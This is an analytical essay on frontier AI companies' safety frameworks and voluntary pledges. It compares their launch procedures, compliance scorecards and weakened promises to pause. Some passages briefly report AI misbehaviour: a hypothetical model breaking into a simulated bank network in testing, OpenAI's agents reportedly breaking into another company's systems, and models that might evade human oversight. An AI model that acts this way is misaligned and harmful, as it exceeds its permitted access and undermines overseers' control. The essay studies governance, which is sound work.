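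On safety cases, companies are furthest from meeting the recommendation to make them quantitative. Developers usually argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would contain it, or that it is unlikely to try anything harmful. The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it no longer holds once a model reaches the threshold. Some companies mention safety cases, but Stelling and colleagues found none that showed in advance why its safeguards would keep the risk within its limits, or that set a measurable target, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round a model's refusals. The field has little experience to draw on. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as nascent.

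Nobody outside Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind has to approve a launch under their frameworks. The closest thing to an outside veto is the power Anthropic's trustees have in cases that rest largely on comparisons with competitors. Anthropic has also promised outside review of a Risk Report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. But they receive the report up to a week after the board and trustees do, when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it, so they can criticise the decision but not prevent it. Anthropic writes in the same policy that it would be best for the industry if third parties determined whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, which is very close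 to what the Venice signatories wanted.

The companies' frameworks match the recommendations best on timing. The signatories firmly asked for a safety case only before deployment and left governments to decide whether to require approval before further training, whereas OpenAI's Critical rule already applies during development. Such a rule depends on testing during training, but seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored 10% or less for saying how often they would test. Naver, a South Korean company, was one of the exceptions and promised tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Staff may also use a model before the company publishes an analysis of its risks. Anthropic has 30 days to publish one after finding that a model its staff already use carries significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed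 publicly.

### One model, two procedures

Suppose a company plans to release a model called Heron on 1 June. On 18 May its testers tell Heron to steal customer records from a realistic copy of a bank's network, with no further instructions. Heron finds flaws that nobody knew about and gets in without help. The ability appeared late in training, so earlier tests missed it.

The table compares how Heron would be handled under the Venice procedure and under OpenAI's framework. It assumes that the country has adopted the whole Venice procedure, including the optional approval by experts. Under OpenAI's framework, Heron would probably count as Critical.

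| Step | Venice procedure | OpenAI's framework | Who may say stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test result | The company discloses it to the national authority | An internal safety group advises the company's leaders | Venice: the company or the state. OpenAI: its leaders |
| Further training | Waits until independent experts approve a safety case | Halts until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Venice: the experts. OpenAI: its leaders |
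| The argument for launching | A quantitative case that Heron is safe | Evidence that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The company, in both |
| Outside checks | Auditors examine the company's staff, systems and records | Outside testers take part if OpenAI invites them | Neither group; they report what they find |
| The launch | Goes ahead only if the experts approve | Goes ahead if the leaders approve | Venice: the experts or the company. OpenAI: its leaders |
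| After the launch | Automated checks shut Heron down outside the conditions in its safety case | The company monitors use and can withdraw access | Venice: the company or the state, as well as the automated checks. OpenAI: the company |

Under OpenAI's framework, Heron could still launch on 1 June if the safeguards were ready. Under the Venice procedure, the launch would almost certainly be delayed, since nobody could write, audit and approve a convincing safety case in two weeks. The experts would also have to decide whether to take safeguards into account when applying the Beijing line. A more lenient panel could accept strong safeguards, but a strict one might reject Heron however good they were, and the company would then have to remove the ability or abandon the model.

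If the government left out the optional approval, the company would make the final decision under both procedures, though under the Venice procedure an independent audit would come first.

OpenAI faced a similar situation in August 2026, when early tests of its Astra model suggested a big advance in cyberattack abilities and the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold. That is close to the burden of proof the scientists wanted. OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, but did not offer them a veto. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*.

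Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so it would not commit the company to delaying Heron. Anthropic could still choose to hold the model back.

### How the twelve frameworks scored

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks comes from Stelling and colleagues, who work or worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. In December 2025 they published scores for the twelve companies that had produced a framework after the Seoul summit. Their 65 criteria were based on an earlier proposal that adapts risk management methods from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries to AI.

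The criteria fall into four dimensions. Risk identification covers finding the dangers, including unfamiliar ones. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts and how it measures that risk. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks.

For each criterion, a company gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the framework does not mention the subject, 50% that it covers it moderately well with important gaps, and 100% that it could hardly be better. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". One criterion is whether the company describes, at least in words, the most harm it would accept in each area. Meta got 75% for listing specific catastrophes it wants to prevent, while Google DeepMind got 10% for referring to a heightened risk of severe harm without defining it.

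Stelling and colleagues weighted the criteria by importance within each dimension and gave the four dimensions equal weight. Anthropic's overall score is therefore 34%, the average of its four dimension scores (26%, 21%, 41% and 49%).

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
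| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
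| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copies its peers' best practice on every criterion, which would score 54%, three times the median. I find this the most useful number in the study because at least one company has already put each of those practices in writing, so competitors can't easily call them impossible. The imaginary company would still fall well short of the benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues deliberately set above current industry practice.

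Some of the lowest scores were on subjects the Beijing and Venice signatories cared about most. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. None stated what probability of catastrophe it would consider unacceptable. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would tolerate.

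Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the highest score, 50%, for promises to put development on hold, and the other eight companies got 25% or less. xAI's score is debatable. The company wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, which METR did not count as a condition for halting development. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement. Two of them made the initial scores, two others checked them, and they published their reasons for all 780 scores.

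The scores leave out a great deal:

- They cover only what the frameworks contain. A company with excellent unpublished practices can score badly, and one that ignores its own framework can score well.
- They mostly reward having a process, whether or not it is a good one. A company could set its thresholds too high to catch anything and still get credit for having them.
- A promise to halt is only one criterion among 65, so the overall score is a poor guide to whether a company would stop.

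Other assessments that include system cards and safety research rank the companies differently. One of them, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but it is a reason to treat G42's result with some caution.

### Does young science excuse vague rules?

Companies reply that nobody yet knows how to manage these risks well, so precise rules would soon be wrong. Microsoft says it describes its thresholds in words rather than numbers because understanding of frontier risks is still evolving. Anthropic has evidence for this from its own early rules. It used to require comprehensive tests at least every three months, but found that frequent testing took staff time away from developing better tests. It also abandoned its early threshold for replication. Stelling and colleagues accept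 part of this argument, writing that low scores may be natural in such a new field.

The argument is convincing for test methods and lists of safeguards, but much weaker for governance, which requires no scientific discovery. A company can appoint a senior risk officer, bring in internal auditors and say who makes the final decision without knowing what its next model will be able to do. Yet the median score for having a dedicated risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. The gap between the best existing practices and the typical company is also widest in governance, at 75% against 20%.

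Uncertainty can support caution as well as flexibility. The Venice signatories also started from uncertainty, but concluded that developers should act early and let outsiders check their reasoning. But if the science is too young for precise thresholds, it is probably also too young for the quantitative safety case they asked for. A reasonable compromise would leave the methods flexible and give someone independent the power to reject the result. The companies have moved some way towards accepting this in principle. OpenAI, for example, has called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

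### Frameworks revised since the study

Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Its promises to delay now depend on competitors, so the policy's 50% score for halting development would probably fall if the current version were scored. The governance score might rise, because the trustees can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers.

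In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European law, while keeping its older framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the risk is that they might evade human oversight.

Bigger changes may follow from the events of that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems and Astra approached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would extend its framework across training and deployment. Six weeks later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage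 of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the rules. If it adopts such a requirement, it will go beyond the Venice signatories' firm request on timing. It would meet their optional request only if it also let independent experts refuse permission to continue.

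## How many of the promises have been kept?

Outsiders can find evidence that companies have kept a little over half of the promises researchers have checked. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that sixteen companies met an average of 53% of the criteria for the pledges they made from 2023 onwards. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published the safety framework they promised. Neither figure covers the promise to halt a dangerous model, because researchers have mostly counted things they can look up, such as a published document or a reward for reporting security flaws.

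### The White House commitments

Seven companies made eight commitments at the White House in July 2023, eight more companies joined in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to test their models, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and help with problems such as cancer and climate change. They did not promise to withhold or stop anything. The commitments applied only to future models. For the first seven companies, this meant models more powerful than any then on the market, and for those that joined in September, models more powerful than their own best.

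The text of the commitments doesn't specify how much a company has to do, so Wang and colleagues split it into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original, and wrote criteria for each. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the phrase describes. Two of the researchers separately made all 480 judgements for the 16 companies and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest. They ignored leaks and news reports, so each company could influence its score by deciding what to publish.

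OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon and Meta 67% each, and IBM 53%. Apple scored lowest, with 4 points (13%). The table gives the average for each commitment and shows how Anthropic earned its 24 points.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average of 16 companies | Anthropic's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by insiders and outsiders | 3 | 35% | 3 |
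| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% | 4 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | 2 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 2 |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | 4, by default |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 7 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 2 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 53% | 24 |

Anthropic earned all seven reporting points with two documents, the model card for Claude 3 and an addendum for Claude 3.5. It earned a point for sharing information with the government because it gave the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after their release. It lost a point on model weights because its policy described tools for managing access but did not specify that those tools restricted access to the weights. Its training courses earned no points because they taught people to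 use Claude and were not aimed at students or workers in general.

Anthropic got the four points for marking audio and images by default, because its models produced neither. Without those points, it would have 20 out of 26, or 77%. Eight companies got these four points the same way, and removing all such default points from the study lowers the overall average from 53% to about 50%.

Companies did best at marking AI-generated content and much worse at testing models and protecting their weights, which matter more for dangerous capabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the risks listed in the commitments, which include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy itself. Google had tested for many of them, but lost the point because its tests did not cover what can happen when a model uses tools or interacts with other systems.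 OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies with evidence that they had given the government information that was not already public.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero, but their detailed scores average 23%, with ten at zero. The difference is due to Palantir, a data analysis company that does not appear to develop frontier models. It has full marks by default in the detailed scores but zero in the headline result. Leaving Palantir out seems fairest, and gives an average of about 18%. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI then scored highest, with two points out of three.

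### Why a low score is not a proven breach

A zero means that the researchers didn't find sufficient public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work but published too little about it. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises in which staff tried to make its AI systems misbehave, but got no point for internal testing because it didn't show that the exercises covered the right kinds of risk. Google got no point for model-weight security because it had released no information on how it protected the weights of its Gemini models. It almost certainly does protect them, since they are among its most valuable trade secrets.

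Companies also have a reasonable excuse for some of this silence, since a detailed account of how they guard their weights could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point. The others could probably publish a little more without weakening their security.

The companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. A company could comply with the other seven without publishing anything. Missing information is therefore much closer to a broken promise under the public reporting commitment, and the average score of 64% for it is probably the study's best evidence on compliance. On average, companies missed more than a third of the points for telling the public about their models, including their limits, suitable uses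 and test results. Even OpenAI missed two of the seven points. The system card for its o1 model described several safety problems but not the model's limitations more generally, and OpenAI listed forbidden uses but not appropriate ones.

Some of the scores are probably too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other actions worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Cohere and Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests models, earned the point for outside testing by taking part in a single public event. All sixteen companies earned a point for joining the same government-run consortium.

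Some companies credited themselves even more generously in their own progress reports. Meta counted the public release of information about its models as sharing information with companies and governments. Wang and colleagues had already credited Meta for this under public reporting, and they required more than public disclosure for the commitment on sharing information. Salesforce cited a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting security flaws, without stating that it covered the company's AI systems.

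### Did the pledge change what companies did?

A high score doesn't show that a company changed its behaviour because of the pledge, since the study doesn't establish what companies were doing before they signed or compare them with similar companies that never signed. Salesforce signed in September 2023, but its point for protecting children rests on a source from 2019. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which companies also do to advertise them.

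The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later. The two extra months are unlikely to explain such a large gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, were the six highest scorers. The association may have helped them, but they earned some of their points for belonging to it, and they also have the most money to spend on safety staff and documentation.

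The pledge may still have had some effect. A public promise can give safety staff an argument to use with their managers, and the first companies to sign may have encouraged others to adopt the same practices. The study can't separate these effects from what the companies would have done anyway.

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future pledges:

1. **Be precise.** A commitment should give a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. A promise to do "internal testing", for example, could state how much testing and for which risks.
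2. **Give different companies different commitments.** It makes little sense to ask a company that mostly uses other developers' models to improve its protection of model weights. A later White House pledge, on sexual images made without consent, gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.
3. **Let the public check.** Companies could publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did for each commitment, and what they would not have done otherwise. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its actions to its promises, although it is the company's own account.

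The White House accord of September 2026 follows the second recommendation fairly well, since it applies to developers of frontier models. But its outside auditors report to a committee of each company's board, so the public will probably still depend on what the companies decide to publish.

### The Seoul frameworks

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company published one by the deadline. The deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Anthropic had published its framework well before the Seoul summit, while several other companies published or revised theirs only in the last days before Paris.

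The Midas Project (2025), a technology watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Six of the sixteen got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The grades reflect one group's view of quality as well as compliance.

METR's list from March 2025 looks better for the companies because it counts any published framework for severe risks, even an incomplete one. Ten of the original sixteen companies had one, although xAI's was only a draft. According to MLex (2025), Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February, three days before the summit. Nvidia and Magic also had frameworks by March, bringing the total to twelve out of twenty.

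By December 2025, xAI had belatedly replaced its draft with a finished framework. METR still listed the same twelve companies as in March, so none of the eight that missed the deadline had caught up in the following nine months.

The most recent check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), was published in July with evidence up to 3 June and covers seven of the twenty signatories. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework more than two years after signing.

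| Status of the framework | Companies | Latest check |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | December 2025; June 2026 for Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung Electronics | March 2025; still not among the twelve in December 2025 |
| Not published | Mistral AI, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | June 2026 |
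| Not published | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | December 2025 |

Companies in the second and fourth rows may have published something in 2026, but the index does not cover them.

How many companies kept the promise depends on how strictly one reads it. METR did not count IBM's summary of how it already governs its AI or Samsung's framework for AI on its devices, but it did count Cohere's framework, which is mostly about harms such as malware and discrimination. Only nine of the twelve frameworks have capability thresholds, so a strict reader might put compliance at nine out of twenty, although the Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold. Stelling and colleagues also gave most of the frameworks low scores, which suggests that a published framework can still be poor.

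Some of the companies without a framework could argue that they have no model near the frontier, so a policy on severe risks would have nothing to cover. That is a fair point about the danger they pose, but a weaker excuse for breaking the promise. They knew what kind of models they built when they signed, and they could easily have written a short document explaining why those models were not dangerous.

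Companies also have to put their published frameworks into practice. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having done most of this work, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still doing it. Anthropic's status is based on its own answers to a survey, and nobody outside the companies has confirmed how far the work has got. The institute's earlier *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) also listed xAI as having put most of its framework into practice, based on xAI's own account. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, which may be the only reason it appears to have moved backwards.

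### Chinese companies and their own pledge

All three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments are among the eight without a framework. Elmgren, Singer and Guest concluded in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025) that none of the three had fulfilled the commitments, and described compliance elsewhere as patchy. Twelve of the other 17 signatories have published a framework, so the Chinese companies have done worse, but three companies are too few to support a general conclusion. Two of them had also joined only three days before the deadline. Mistral had nine months to publish a framework and did not, although the French government was hosting the summit in its home city.

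Most big Chinese developers did not sign the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a separate pledge organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body linked to a state research academy. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the pledge is worded similarly to the Seoul commitments. The companies promised to test their models for severe threats by trying to make them misbehave, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up teams or other structures responsible for the security of their most advanced systems.

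The organisers restated the pledge in Shanghai in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. By then the pledge came under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that represents China in discussions with other countries' AI safety institutes. Elmgren and colleagues considered DeepSeek's absence from this second round a reason for concern.

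A reader who commented on their article called this highly misleading. According to the comment, the second round was the alliance's plan for future work, which no company had yet been asked to sign, and DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first pledge, seven months after signing it. If that is right, DeepSeek's absence from the second round shows very little. The finding that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI remain in breach of the Seoul commitments would still stand, because those are international commitments, separate from the domestic pledge. DeepSeek never signed them.

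No independent group has scored each company on China's domestic pledge, as Wang and colleagues did for the American one. The new association is not well placed to do it, because when Elmgren and colleagues wrote, it had no staff or budget of its own and was mainly a way for China to take part in international discussions.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI accompanied their July 2025 framework with tests of Chinese and foreign models for frontier risks. Elmgren and colleagues considered this a significant step forward, because Chinese evaluators had paid little attention to risks such as AI systems deceiving people or helping with weapons of mass destruction. The framework does not fulfil other companies' promises, however, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had published none of their own as of June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

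A count of voluntary promises leaves out the binding rules that Chinese companies must follow. They must remove unlawful AI-generated content, correct the model that produced it and report the incident to the authorities. Companies bound by such rules have less reason to advertise their good intentions. But the rules mostly cover models' output, and the Future of Life Institute notes that the reporting duty isn't directly tied to catastrophic risks. This makes them a poor substitute for a promise to test whether a model can assist with biological weapons.

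### Where the scorecards disagree

The *AI Safety Index* covers more of what companies do than a count of frameworks does. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded nine companies. The risk assessment area covers tests that companies have carried out rather than just promised. The current harms area covers safety benchmark results, how well safeguards resist attack, and how companies respond to serious incidents.

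| Company | White House commitments, evidence to December 2024 | Seoul framework | Index, overall | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | C | C+ | C |
| Google | 77% | Published | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 67% | Published | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Not published | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Did not sign | D- | F | C- |
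| xAI | Did not sign | Published | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | F | F | D- |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | Not published | F | F | F |

The scorecards broadly agree on the top three companies, though not on their order. OpenAI came first on the White House commitments, while The Midas Project and the index's experts both put Anthropic first. Meta was judged to have kept two-thirds of its White House commitments, but the index's experts gave it a D+. The results differ partly because a company could earn a White House point with one adequate document, while the experts graded against an absolute scale on which no company reached a B overall.

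xAI shows how little a published framework can mean. The index's experts gave the company an F overall, and the Future of Life Institute found no procedure that links crossing a threshold to a decision about release. Z.ai never published the framework it had promised and still finished slightly ahead of xAI. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also did better than Meta on current harms, so a company's record on paperwork is not a reliable guide to how its models behave.

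The index is also an imperfect measure of kept promises. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the 37 indicators include whether a company has endorsed the 2025 statement calling for one and whether it answered the institute's survey. No company had promised to do either. The experts also marked companies down for weakening their promises, which isn't a breach. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the experts agreed. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published a reason for every score.

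Like the other scorecards, the index depends mainly on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it could not verify individual claims and had to assume official reports were truthful. If a company overstated its safety tests, its grade would probably be too high.

The evidence behind the index is more useful where it concerns one specific promise. Since August 2024, Anthropic has published the system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything) for its website and apps. It promised to log changes to them and has done so, although the programmer Simon Willison found that the published versions leave out the descriptions of the tools the model can use. Meta promised in the second version of its framework to publish a detailed description of how it intends each of its frontier systems to behave, but had not done so by June 2026.

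xAI made its promise after two incidents in 2025, in which unauthorised changes to the prompts led its Grok chatbot to censor political information and later to make racially charged statements. It published the prompts and promised to update them regularly. By June 2026 it had not updated the public copy since the previous December. That could be a lapse, or xAI may not have changed the prompts in the meantime, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing the instructions that Grok actually receives.

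## Have companies weakened their promises?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both weakened their promises to stop. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with narrower ones that depend on its competitors. OpenAI had already reserved the right in April 2025 to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Reviewers accuse Google DeepMind and Meta of similar retreats, but the evidence is less clear. Counts of kept promises largely miss these changes, because a company that withdraws a promise before having to act on it hasn't broken it. The same companies have also made some of their rules stricter, sometimes in the same revision.

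### Anthropic's policy since 2023

Anthropic's first policy required a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, at each capability threshold. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company falls behind on the safeguards. Anthropic specified the safeguards for the second and third levels but left those for the fourth and higher levels largely undefined. The promise to pause was therefore fairly clear, but nobody could tell in advance what would end a pause at the most dangerous levels.

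The company has revised the policy eight times, five of them in 2026.

| Version | Date | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version, with the promise to pause | |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | New threshold for automated AI research | Replication threshold becomes a checkpoint; longer gaps between tests |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
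| 2.2 | May 2025 | | Third-level security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases | Promises to delay now depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Explicit statement that Anthropic may pause in other cases | Narrower reading of the automated-research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trustees can request outside review and must approve the reviewers | |
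| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New-weapons threshold covers less destructive weapons | The same threshold requires more help from the model |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose when it removes material from public Risk Reports | Fewer employees are sure to see the full reports |

Two of the early changes came just as a rule had begun to cause difficulty. In October 2024 Anthropic reported four small failures to follow its own rules. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these failures posed minimal risk and argued, sensibly, that rushed tests are worse tests, but it still responded to a missed deadline by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

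In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards for the first time and removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its security had to stop. It said the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft by an employee. This reasoning is plausible for biological weapons, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could have met the original standard in time.

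The February 2026 rewrite was a much bigger change. Until then Anthropic had kept its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic now promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead or if all its close competitors are careful. If it is ahead, the delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The delay can therefore end when a competitor catches up, even if Anthropic's model has become no safer.

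Some of the later amendments are hard to classify as weaker or stronger. Under the February version, a model crossed the threshold for new weapons if it significantly helped a team make something far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May, the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist. A model that halved the time such specialists need, but could not replace any of them, might have crossed the old threshold and not the new one.

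Anthropic also edited the threshold for automated research twice. It specified in April that the overall pace of progress had to double, and in July that a steady pace would not count. Both edits make the threshold harder to reach on at least one reading of the February text. If they were meant to keep the company from reaching it, they failed, because Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold.

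### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the February rewrite. One was that test results were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use these tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

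Another reason was politics. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would prompt governments and other companies to act together, but governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The company also doubted that it could, alone, meet the requirements at the highest levels. RAND, whose security scale Anthropic uses, considers the top level of that scale "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

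The argument about impossible requirements is weaker than it looks. A company that promises to pause until it meets a standard has in effect promised to stop if it can't meet it, and many people outside the company thought that was the purpose of the promise. Ambiguous tests can also be a reason for more caution, so Anthropic had previously added safeguards when it couldn't rule out that a model needed them.

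In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. He also asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If a strict promise had that effect, withdrawing it could lead competitors to weaken their own policies.

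Anthropic still asks more of the industry than it will promise alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants laws that slow it down. He proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself.

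### Clauses about competitors elsewhere

When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it added a clause that lets it loosen its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026). In announcing the change, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions narrow the clause, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them.

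The reasoning behind the clause is that criminals who can already use a competitor's unprotected model gain little from a second one. That is fair as long as the first model stays available and unprotected. If the competitor later adds safeguards to its model or withdraws it, OpenAI's model could become the easier one to misuse, and OpenAI would need to restore its own safeguards quickly.

Even with this clause, OpenAI must follow its requirements if it knows nothing about its competitors, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay would not apply in that case.

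Google DeepMind has a vaguer caveat. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, without specifying which organisations or how many would have to fall short. Meta's promise to stop also depends on competitors, because it covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

### An example with two companies

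An example from game theory shows why companies want such clauses. Suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, are each about to finish a dangerous model, and each can stop or continue. Higher numbers mean better outcomes for the company, counting both its profits and its safety.

| | Beta stops | Beta continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha stops** | Alpha 3, Beta 3 | Alpha 0, Beta 4 |
| **Alpha continues** | Alpha 4, Beta 0 | Alpha 1, Beta 1 |

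Both companies would rather stop together and get 3 each than race and get 1 each. But if Beta stops, Alpha gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If Beta continues, Alpha gets 1 by continuing and 0 by stopping. So Alpha does better by continuing, whatever Beta does. Beta is in the same position, so both continue and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

An unconditional promise doesn't help Alpha, because if Alpha stops regardless of what Beta does, Beta continues and Alpha gets 0. This is essentially Anthropic's argument against its old policy.

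Now suppose Alpha promises to stop if Beta does, and Beta believes it. Beta can no longer get 4, the reward for continuing while Alpha stops, because Alpha will continue if Beta does. Beta has to choose between 3 for stopping and 1 for continuing, so it stops, and Alpha does too.

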